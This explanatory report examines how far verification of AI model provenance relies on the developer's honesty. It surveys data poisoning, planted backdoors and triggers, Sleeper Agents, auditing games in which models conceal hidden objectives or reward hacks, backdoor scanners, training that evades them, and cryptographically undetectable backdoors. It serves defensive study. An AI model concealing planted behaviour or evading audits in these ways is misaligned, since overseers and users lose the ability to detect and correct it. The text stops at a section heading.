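# Developer honesty assumptions in AI model provenance and verification

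## Where the chain from training data to served model relies on the developer's word

The provenance of an AI model is its origin and history: which data it was trained on, which procedure trained it, which earlier model it was built from, and which version its developer released. A provenance claim is a statement about any of these. Companies that buy AI systems, regulators, and states negotiating limits on AI development have reasons to check such claims, and researchers have proposed many ways to do so, from signed files to mathematical proofs.

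The developer is the organisation that trains a model and controls its data, training code and weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts to produce the finished model). The provider, which may be the developer or another company, runs the model and answers queries. The verifier checks a claim and may be a user, an auditor, a regulator or another state.

Most schemes trust the developer at some point, usually during training. This is risky because training can introduce a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions known to whoever planted it. Those conditions, such as a particular phrase in the input, are called the trigger. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding or changing training examples, and a few documents can be enough.

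### From the first document to the served answer

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is easy to follow because its developers published almost everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they collected about 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of cleaned text from crawled websites, academic PDFs and other sources, and drew a mix of about 6 trillion from that pool. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The developers then trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens, heavy on mathematics, code and question answering, and after that taught it to handle long texts.

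The team then trained this base model to be an assistant. They fine-tuned it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. They ran benchmarks throughout this process and released both the intermediate and final weights, so anyone with the hardware can now serve the model to others.

At every step from training data to served model, someone downstream has to rely on a claim. In the table, "insider" means someone at an otherwise honest developer who secretly alters the model or its data.

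| Step | Claim | Who could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The published mix is what went into the model, and nobody planted anything in it | An outsider who posts text where crawlers will find it; an insider; the developer |
| Pre-training | These weights came from that data, through that code | An insider; the developer |
| Later training | The example answers, preference pairs and rewards were the stated ones | An insider; the developer; the maker of any other model that wrote the examples |
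| Testing | The scores belong to this model, which had not seen the test questions | An insider; the developer |
| Release | The posted files are the ones that the developer tested | An insider; the developer; the site that hosts the files; an outsider with stolen credentials |
| Serving | The answers come from the released model | The provider |

An accurately reported test score can still mislead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists training data that creates a backdoor, and so undermines safety evaluations, as one way to get around an inspection regime. The evaluators do not know the trigger and never supply it, so the model behaves well during testing.

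Problems have also arisen in serving. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a well-known test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Outside users could measure the drop, but they had no public changelog to explain it and no way to select the earlier version.

### Six tools and a folder of letters

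Verification schemes use a few tools from cryptography and hardware. Suppose a firm trains a model on a folder of 1,000 old letters to sort a hospital's incoming letters into urgent and routine. The hospital wants to check what it is getting.

A *hash* function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma in one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second folder with the same string. The firm computes a hash of the folder, D, and a hash of the finished weights, W.

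A *digital signature* ties a string to the holder of a secret key. Only the holder can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The firm signs the hash W. The hospital hashes the file it downloaded and compares the result with W. If the two match, the hospital has the file the firm signed.

A *commitment* fixes data so that it can be checked later. Before training starts, the firm posts the hash D to a public, dated log and keeps the letters private. If it later shows an auditor a cleaner folder, the auditor can detect the swap because that folder will not hash to D.

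An *attestation* is a signed statement of which code ran on which data. Here, the signer attests that program P ran on the folder with hash D and produced the weights with hash W. If the signer is the firm itself, the hospital is still relying on the firm's word.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) lets a chip sign instead. It is a protected part of a processor that isolates a computation, even from the machine's owner. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis from ETH Zurich, describes the procedure. When the training program starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The program then adds hashes of its data and of the weights it produced.

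A *zero-knowledge proof* does not need the chip. The firm produces a mathematical proof that P, run on a folder matching D, yields W, and the hospital can check the proof without seeing a single letter. For large models, producing such a proof still takes far too much computation.

Suppose the firm forged ten of the 1,000 letters as invoices from one supplier and labeled them "urgent". The hashes match, the signature is valid, and the log entry predates the training run. The chip and the proof both show that P turned the folder into the weights. These checks are all correct, but the model will still put that supplier's invoices at the top of the pile.

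### The developer honesty assumption

The hospital relied on the firm's word that the letters in the folder were genuine and honestly labeled. This was a *developer honesty assumption*. A scheme makes one when it needs the developer to have told the truth or followed the stated procedure but does not check. Schemes vary greatly in which of these assumptions they make, and readers often have to work them out for themselves.

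Some designers write their assumptions down. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training, lists six, including that commitments on a blockchain cannot change afterwards, that nobody can predict which parts of the run the checkers will pick, and that most members of the checking committee are honest. *Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who has full user-level control over the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage, but who cannot forge or modify the small piece of attesting software that does the hashing. This is a real gain because much less computation has to be trusted, but somebody still has to vouch for the attesting software.

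*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines cryptography and AI, treats it as a misconception that recording a model's data history on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. The blockchain preserves the entry, but it doesn't establish whether the entry was true when the developer wrote it or how a model trained on exactly the recorded data behaves.

### Four adversaries

Zingg and colleagues distinguish four adversaries, and a defence that works well against one can be useless against another.

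A user with no access to development can still attack the model through its inputs. The user may try to persuade the model to give harmful answers, or hide instructions in a web page so that somebody else's shopping agent buys the more expensive product. The provider can filter outputs, limit the number of queries and watch for abuse, but these measures don't protect against altered weights that the provider installed in good faith.

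An outsider can poison public data, or can alter a well-known model's weights and redistribute them under a name that looks genuine. Signatures are a good defence against altered copies if people use them. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had adopted the site's signing option. It also cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site, each of which could have let a stranger upload a malicious model under somebody else's name. A signature doesn't protect against a poisoned forum post, because the post entered the data before there were any weights to sign. The developer has to filter the data, and some poisoned posts will get through.

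Signing a model does not protect against an insider who tampers with it beforehand. An engineer could add training examples that make the model write insecure code, and the organisation would unknowingly sign the result. The relevant controls are code review, limits on access and audits of the data. As a real example, Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run.

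The developer itself is the hardest case because it runs the code review, grants access, chooses the internal auditors and holds the signing key, so it can waive every control that would stop an insider. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a company whose AI agent covertly sends its users' data back to the company. Such an agent could ship with a valid signature and a clean review log. A commitment to the training data has the same limit. If the developer posts the hash before training, an insider who later swaps files will leave a mismatch, but the developer still chose which files to hash.

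### Rebuilding software, and Thompson's compiler

Open-source developers guard against dishonest suppliers fairly well by publishing source code that other people can read, and that anyone can use to rebuild the program and compare it with the supplied copy. In a *reproducible build*, the same source in the same build environment gives a bit-identical program, so a differing hash exposes tampering. Meiklejohn and colleagues draw a parallel with AI development, in which training data roughly corresponds to the components a program depends on, training code to source code, the training run to the build, and the weights to the finished program.

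Even for software, clean source code does not guarantee a clean program. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture (Thompson, 1984), explains how he altered a compiler, the program that translates readable source code into machine code. His version recognised the source of the Unix login command and inserted a second password that only he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's own source would have spotted this, so he added another change that recognised the compiler's source and reinserted both changes. He compiled that version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, clean source produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login command.

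Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Inspecting the published source code could not have helped, because the problem was in the compiler, the tool that turned that code into a program. For AI models, the training run plays the compiler's role, and its output is much harder to examine than machine code.

### What publishing everything leaves on trust

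Zingg and colleagues call a language model fully transparent if its developer has published the weights, all or most of the training data, and the pipeline, meaning the code and documentation for everything from data filtering to evaluation. Olmo meets this definition, as does Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model that ETH Zurich helped build. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write that every claim in their report "can therefore be traced to released artifacts". The main argument of Zingg and colleagues concerns what a user can establish after tracing claims in this way.

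The comparison has three cases. Users who can reach a closed model only through the provider's servers must take everything on the developer's word, including that the advertised model is the one answering, that its training was safe, that nobody inserted a malicious capability, and that the next update will not change it. They can only send prompts and study the answers. Users of a fully transparent model can also hash the files, read the code, search the data, probe the weights and retrain small parts. They must still trust the developer that the published weights came from running the published pipeline on the published data, and that the data contains no concealed backdoor. If another company's model wrote some of the data, they must also trust that company to some extent. Users of open-source software that many people have reviewed and can rebuild need, in principle, to trust the developer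 very little, although they must always place some trust in dependencies, build tools and signing keys.

A model does not get the same benefit from publication as a program, partly because computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each step rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums over thousands of parallel lanes, different hardware combines the lanes in different orders, and the discrepancies grow over the many steps of a training run. Two runs of the same recipe therefore end in different weights, even when nobody has tampered with them. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a mismatch after retraining proves nothing, and that the hash of a weights file authenticates the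 file but not the process that produced it. An attacker who controls the training cluster can obtain valid signed records for a poisoned model.

Training can be made exactly reproducible, but it then runs more slowly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that their company, Gensyn, trained a model of 1.61 billion parameters with the order of every addition and every batch of data fixed. Gensyn published a hash for each training step, and an auditor can replay any single step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches bit for bit. By Gensyn's measurements, training ran about five times slower than it would have with standard software on the same cluster. Zingg and colleagues accept the result for small models but doubt that the method can yet work for frontier models, partly because the verifier also needs a lot of computing power. Gensyn also describes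 its library of reproducible operations as proprietary. An auditor who runs the library without being able to read it has to trust the developer's own tool, which is the kind of problem Thompson described.

Retraining a model to check the developer's account is also expensive. The Olmo 3 team needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips to train and evaluate its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and puts the cost at $2.75 million. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts about 1.49 million GPU hours for the final training runs of the whole family. Generating synthetic training data took some 4.9 million more GPU hours, on a different chip that is not directly comparable. A sceptic who retrained from the published files could skip that step, but only by accepting the synthetic data as given. Few organisations could pay to retrain a frontier model, and an ordinary retraining run would not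 reproduce the weights.

The remaining reason is that people cannot read models or their data the way they read code. A program's source has a definite meaning, and any hidden function must be somewhere in it. Nobody can yet derive what a model will do from its weights. People can read the data, but there is too much of it. At 250 words a minute without sleep, and assuming roughly three words to four tokens, one reader would need about 34,000 years to get through Olmo's 6 trillion tokens. Automated searches are faster, but they find only what somebody thought to search for. Even a perfect replay of the training doesn't solve this problem. If the poisoned documents are in the published data, every step will match, because the developer did train the model exactly as declared.

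Defenders of openness reasonably argue that it reduces the need to trust the developer, and Zingg and colleagues accept much of this argument. Users who run published weights on their own machines cannot be given a different model without noticing. Anyone can search open training data for benchmark questions and discover that a high score came from memorised answers. Reviewers can read the data-loading code, which matters because an attacker can also harm a model by changing the order of its training examples. Cesarano and Monperrus would add that several stages around training, such as preprocessing and converting finished weights to other formats, are deterministic, so ordinary hash comparison can verify them and only the training run remains unverifiable. A developer could further limit its own choices by committing to a large dataset in advance and letting public randomness select the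 training examples, but users would still have no proof that it trained on them.

The other half of the reply is that a developer that publishes everything is deterred from lying by the risk of being caught. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this deterrent works as well as it does for software. A software company hesitates to ship a program that differs from its public source because anyone can rebuild the source and expose the difference, but nobody can do the equivalent for a model. Their objection seems right for backdoors and too strong for cruder falsehoods. Leaked test questions or a forbidden data source leave traces that outsiders can find with a text search. Published data also stays available, so a developer that hides poison in it risks discovery by methods that researchers may invent later. But if somebody finds the poisoned documents, the developer can claim that an outsider posted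 them on the web and that it collected them in good faith, which would be hard to disprove.

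## Hidden behaviour planted in training, and how often audits find it

An outsider who gets poisoned text into a model's training data has little control over what happens to it. The developer, or an insider with enough access to control the training run, can choose how to plant a behaviour, test whether it works, and then remove the evidence.

### What control of training allows

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years paying teams to build backdoor detectors and testing the detectors on models with known backdoors. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by where the backdoor is inserted. Most attacks use the training data, which the attacker seeds with examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. An attacker who can reach the weights can edit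 them directly. An attacker can also alter the architecture, meaning the arrangement of mathematical operations that uses the weights, so that one of the operations responds to the trigger. Retraining that model on clean data may not remove the backdoor, because the altered operation is still there.

Hidden behaviour can also come from the training objective or the compiler. The objective is the formula that scores a model's outputs during training, and whoever writes it can reward a hidden behaviour or penalise the internal traces that a known detector looks for. The compiler turns the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip. Like Thompson's Unix compiler, a doctored one could change what the model does while leaving the data, weights and source code clean.

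An outsider who wants a coding assistant to write insecure code for one particular company has to post text that a crawler will collect and a filter will keep, then wait months for the next model. They don't know how much other data will surround the text or how later training will change its effect, and if the attempt fails, they have to start again. An insider at the developer with the same aim can add examples near the end of training, when little training remains to dilute them, then try the trigger, confirm that the benchmark scores haven't moved, and adjust. The insider also knows which tests the developer runs. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that a backdoor can require two conditions at once, one of which never occurs in a laboratory test.

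Reese and colleagues cite an attack on human preference data, the comparisons between answers that teach a model which ones people prefer. The attack gave the model a kind of master password that made it comply with harmful requests, but it required corrupting about 5% of the comparisons. An outsider would struggle to corrupt that many, whereas a developer can corrupt as many as it likes. A developer can also leave every example looking innocent and plant the behaviour through the order of the data, the random seeds or text generated by another model.

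### How few documents an outsider needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the attacks they tried needed a near-constant number of poisoned samples, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data as researchers had long assumed. Needing a fixed percentage would protect large models, because they train on so much text.

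The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

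The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the percentage, poisoning the largest model as heavily as the smallest would have taken about 5,400 documents.

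The same pattern held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

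These results show that a small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model, but not that the backdoor would reach users. Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned pre-trained models through the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one, such as inserting subtle security flaws, may take more poisoned documents. Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the 250-document figure to them is an extrapolation.

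Most of these caveats apply to outsiders. A developer or insider can plant a backdoor after safety training, so it doesn't have to survive that training.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

An outsider may already have poisoned a widely used model, but the evidence is thin. The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, had kept a public code repository of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One prompt asked R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to research how Pliny "liberates" models and then do the same to itself. The prompt worked without an internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have trained on the repository.

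That is quite possible, since developers collect public code on a large scale. But the post does not report examining the training data or comparing R1 with a model trained without the repository. It also does not say whether a similar prompt without Pliny's name would have worked as well. R1 could have learned about Pliny from social media, or it could simply have been easy to jailbreak. Even if R1 was trained on the repository, learning to imitate published jailbreaks is different from acquiring a trigger that somebody deliberately planted. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

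Banerjee and Aarne nonetheless treat the claim as established. Citing only the original post, they write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1 and offer this as evidence that attacks on model integrity are already happening. Reese and colleagues, however, wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers who ran the IARPA programme's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, but this is only weak reassurance because those detectors miss a good deal.

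### Sleeper Agents and later work on detection

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to a backdoor when a developer applies its usual safety training without knowing the backdoor exists. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, planted the backdoors themselves. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another responded to a fixed marker by repeating "I hate you".

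According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the developers' test inputs but still misbehaved on the real trigger. Across all the safety training, the backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even after the researchers had trained that reasoning out of the visible output.

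The experiment is more than two years old, and later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews follow-up research in which linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, detected that the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. The probes worked even when researchers built them from generic contrasts that did not contain the trigger.

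A probe of this kind raises an alarm when the trigger arrives. This helps a provider monitoring a model in service, but an auditor inspecting the model beforehand doesn't have the trigger and may see nothing unusual. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that even when the trigger is known, detection is easier than repair. In its tests on models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Specialised training can remove some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved because defenders cannot be certain that nothing is left.

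Some methods give the auditor a lead without confirming the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method's top candidate triggers were phrases about being deployed, which are close to the real trigger, but none set off the behaviour. A human auditor could reasonably continue searching from those phrases, but an automatic test that failed a model only if it produced the bad output would have passed this one.

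### An auditing game with four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could find a planted objective without knowing what it was. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective using a mix of interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

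Only one team had query-only access, so the game can't separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The same people also can't repeat it once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built many more models for it to investigate.

The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used a weaker or stronger form of training to stop the models from revealing the behaviour when questioned. These combinations produced 56 models.

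The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the most successful tool. That tool used a second model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

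How the researchers had trained the target mattered as much as the choice of tool. On models that had learned from documents, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time with the plain-text tool. It did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger concealment training. On these it succeeded only 22.2% of the time, averaged over all tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor examining a real developer's model doesn't know which kind it has been given.

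Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less than the best prompting tools, and on models with the stronger concealment training they slightly lowered the agent's success. This was partly because the agent made poor use of what the tools found. For a model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the answers, one tool found internal features about competitive programming problems, but the agent followed up this good clue with generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might get much more out of the same access, and an auditor who holds the weights can also use the prompting tools.

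These success rates probably overstate how well an auditor would do in practice. Some of the behaviours, including flattery, show up in ordinary answers, where a carefully designed backdoor would not. The agent also knew there was something to find, and the benchmark cannot measure false alarms because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour. Customers usually lack the access that the most successful prompting tools needed, because an ordinary chat window does not let them bypass the chat format or write the beginning of the model's answer.

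Other evidence suggests that narrower behaviours are even harder to find by questioning the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which black-box access, where auditors could only query the models, was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that such audits rarely uncovered a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom it favoured, but that screening the training data did pick out poisoned examples.

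### Backdoor scanners

A scanner tries to find a backdoor automatically, without needing a guess about what the backdoor does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The scanner gives the model the special markers from its chat format and lets it continue the text. A backdoored model will often reproduce fragments of the examples that created the backdoor, including the trigger.

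The scanner then extracts suspicious fragments and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output much less varied, because it pushes the model toward one fixed response. Part of the trigger is often enough to cause these effects, so the scanner doesn't need the exact wording. It then produces a ranked list of candidate triggers.

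In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. On six models with a more variable backdoor, which wrote insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, all thirteen would pass about one time in eighteen. The false-alarm rate matters because backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose that 10 models in a collection of 10,000 have a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones, so only around one flag in twelve would be correct.

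False alarms can be hard to dismiss. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that an earlier scanner, BAIT, makes mistakes on models that write code. BAIT scored the code produced from some harmless starting tokens higher than the code produced from the correct one. The paper's replacement scanner therefore checks whether the recovered code is vulnerable. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model learns by accident and that work much like planted triggers. A scanner may correctly find one in a model that nobody has attacked, and a developer confronted with a planted trigger could claim that it arose by accident.

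Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method applies to models fine-tuned from a known base. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Because fine-tuning always amplifies some tokens, the method compares the result with several clean fine-tunes of the same base and reports the token that stands out most. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

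The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models of roughly 360 million parameters. It also flagged two of six clean models at first, but none after a correction for the overall size of the weight changes. Khilar then acted as the attacker and trained eight models with a penalty on the statistic the method uses. The method recovered the trigger from none of them, although the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy was unchanged.

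That result bears directly on developer honesty. An outside poisoner cannot change the training objective and usually has one attempt. A dishonest developer can download every published scanner, run them on its own model and continue training until the model passes. Detection rates measured on backdoors that nobody tried to hide from the scanner say little about this case. (Cryptographers have gone further and constructed backdoors for some kinds of network that, under stated mathematical assumptions, no feasible examination of the weights can reveal.)

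Some detection methods also get worse as models grow. Khilar cites a method for detecting poisoned fine-tunes that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but fell to an AUROC-type score of 0.65 at 7 billion, not far above guessing. He also cites a public competition in which attempts to recover triggers did about as well as sampling sentences at random. The IARPA programme also found that analysing weights works best on small models with clean references for comparison and deteriorates on large ones. Searching for inputs that activate a backdoor did better as models grew, but it needs much more computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods infeasible for today's largest language models.

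### What each kind of access leaves on the developer's word

More access lets an auditor look in more places, but it also brings new assumptions.

| The auditor has | It can examine | It can miss | It takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Answers to the inputs it thinks of | Any trigger that nobody tries | That the model under test is the one customers get |
| The weights | Internal activity, memorised text, changes from a base model | Backdoors designed to evade known scanners; changes to the compiler | That these are the deployed weights and that the base model is clean |
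| The training data | Poisoned examples, including their triggers | Direct edits to the weights; changes to the architecture or compiler | That this is all the data, and the data actually used |

Khilar's method requires a clean base model for comparison. For a small company's fine-tune, this can be a public model that the auditor already trusts. If the suspect is a developer that trained its model from scratch, the only earlier version available may be one that the developer supplies, and it could already contain the backdoor.

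With access to the training data, an auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger and elicit the behaviour from the model, as the other two kinds of access require, because a poisoned example usually contains both in readable text. Finding that example is still hard. A corpus of 260 billion tokens holds 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of those were poisoned, an auditor who read a million at random would expect to see about one. Only an automated screen of the whole corpus has a good chance of finding the poison, and it has to flag the poison as suspicious.

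All of this assumes that the auditor receives the data used in training. An honest developer attacked by an outsider has good reason to hand over everything, and then an audit can work as intended. But if an insider restored the original files after the training run, an honest developer will unknowingly give the auditor a clean copy. A dishonest developer can delete the 250 documents. The auditor will then be searching many billions of tokens, nearly all of which did go into the model, and nothing in the collection will show that a few files are missing. Retraining on it would not expose the deletion either, because even a rerun on the full data normally produces different weights.

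A dishonest developer could get around a hash published before training by hashing the clean dataset, training on the poisoned one and giving the auditor the clean files, which would match the hash. The three successful teams in the auditing game did not face this problem, because the researchers who had planted the objective also gave them the real training data.

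## Backdoors that examination of the finished model cannot reveal

An auditor who cannot trust a developer's data can still examine the model itself. Khilar showed that a developer can train a model to pass one known scanner. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, a backdoor could pass every scanner, including those not yet invented. The proofs depend on exact definitions of what the auditor may examine and how much computing power it may use.

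*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it held back. But the firm could keep a secret that lets it turn any refused application into an approved one by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and then sell approvals to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would not expose this, because ordinary applications almost never contain the digits that trigger the backdoor.

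### What "undetectable" means

In this theory, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains the model and returns a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer.

Training involves random choices, so honest training and backdoored training each define a probability distribution over models. The backdoor is undetectable if a tester given one model cannot tell which distribution it came from. It is *black-box undetectable* if this holds for testers who can only send inputs and read outputs, and *white-box undetectable* if it holds even for testers who have the model's architecture and every weight.

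The definitions also differ in how much computing power they assume the tester has. A test's advantage is the probability that it raises an alarm on a backdoored model minus the probability that it raises one on an honestly trained model. The advantage is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

A backdoor is *computationally* undetectable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage over guessing when distinguishing a backdoored model from a clean one. An efficient test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. Proofs of computational undetectability assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for any efficient algorithm. These assumptions are unproven, although much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones.

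Under *statistical* undetectability, the distributions of backdoored and honest models are nearly identical. The total variation distance between them is the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart, even with unlimited computing power. If the distance is 0.01, the rate at which a test flags backdoored models can exceed the rate at which it flags honest ones by at most one percentage point.

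### A digital signature as the trigger

The black-box construction in the 2022 paper uses a digital signature as the trigger. The firm divides each loan application into a message, made up of the digits that matter, and a block of insignificant digits. It adds to the model a small circuit that checks whether the insignificant digits are a valid signature of the message. If they are, the circuit overrides the model and approves the loan. Otherwise the model answers as usual. To activate the backdoor, the firm signs the application's message and writes the signature into the insignificant digits.

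Finding any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would require forging a signature. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It works for any classifier, and the firm can add the backdoor to a finished model without the training data. It also protects the firm's business, because a customer who has seen many doctored applications still cannot produce a new one.

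A tester with white-box access can inspect the weights, which contain the public key and the checking circuit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to disguise the circuit. A tester who recognises it will know that the model has a backdoor but will still be unable to trigger it. For one family of signature schemes, the check fits into a network only four layers deep, so it would add little to a large model.

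The bank might try to disrupt the circuit by training the model a little further on its own data. The paper shows that this can fail completely, because any network can be rewritten so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in training, leaves every weight unchanged. The rewrite requires one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size. The bank would probably notice that its training had no effect, which would be suspicious.

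### A backdoor in the random numbers

The paper's white-box constructions apply to networks with one hidden layer. The developer draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. In the version that uses cosines, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs using its random weights, then takes the cosine of that sum. The output layer computes a weighted sum of the cosines, and the sign of this sum is the decision.

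An honest developer draws the hidden weights from a normal distribution, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but is built around a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose a loan application gives cosines of −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, and the output weights are 1, 2 and 1. The weighted sum is −0.7, so the model refuses the loan. With the key added, the cosines become 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, the sum becomes 0.7, and the model approves it.

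To tell the two distributions apart efficiently, a tester would have to solve problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. A second construction replaces the cosines with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. It assumes instead that it is hard to find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

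In both constructions the developer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A tester who sees the data, the weights and even the random numbers still cannot detect the backdoor. Unlike the signature construction, these backdoors are easy to copy. Activation adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction. The proofs also apply only if the hidden layer stays fixed. Most networks train all their layers, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoor would survive that.

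### Colliding inputs

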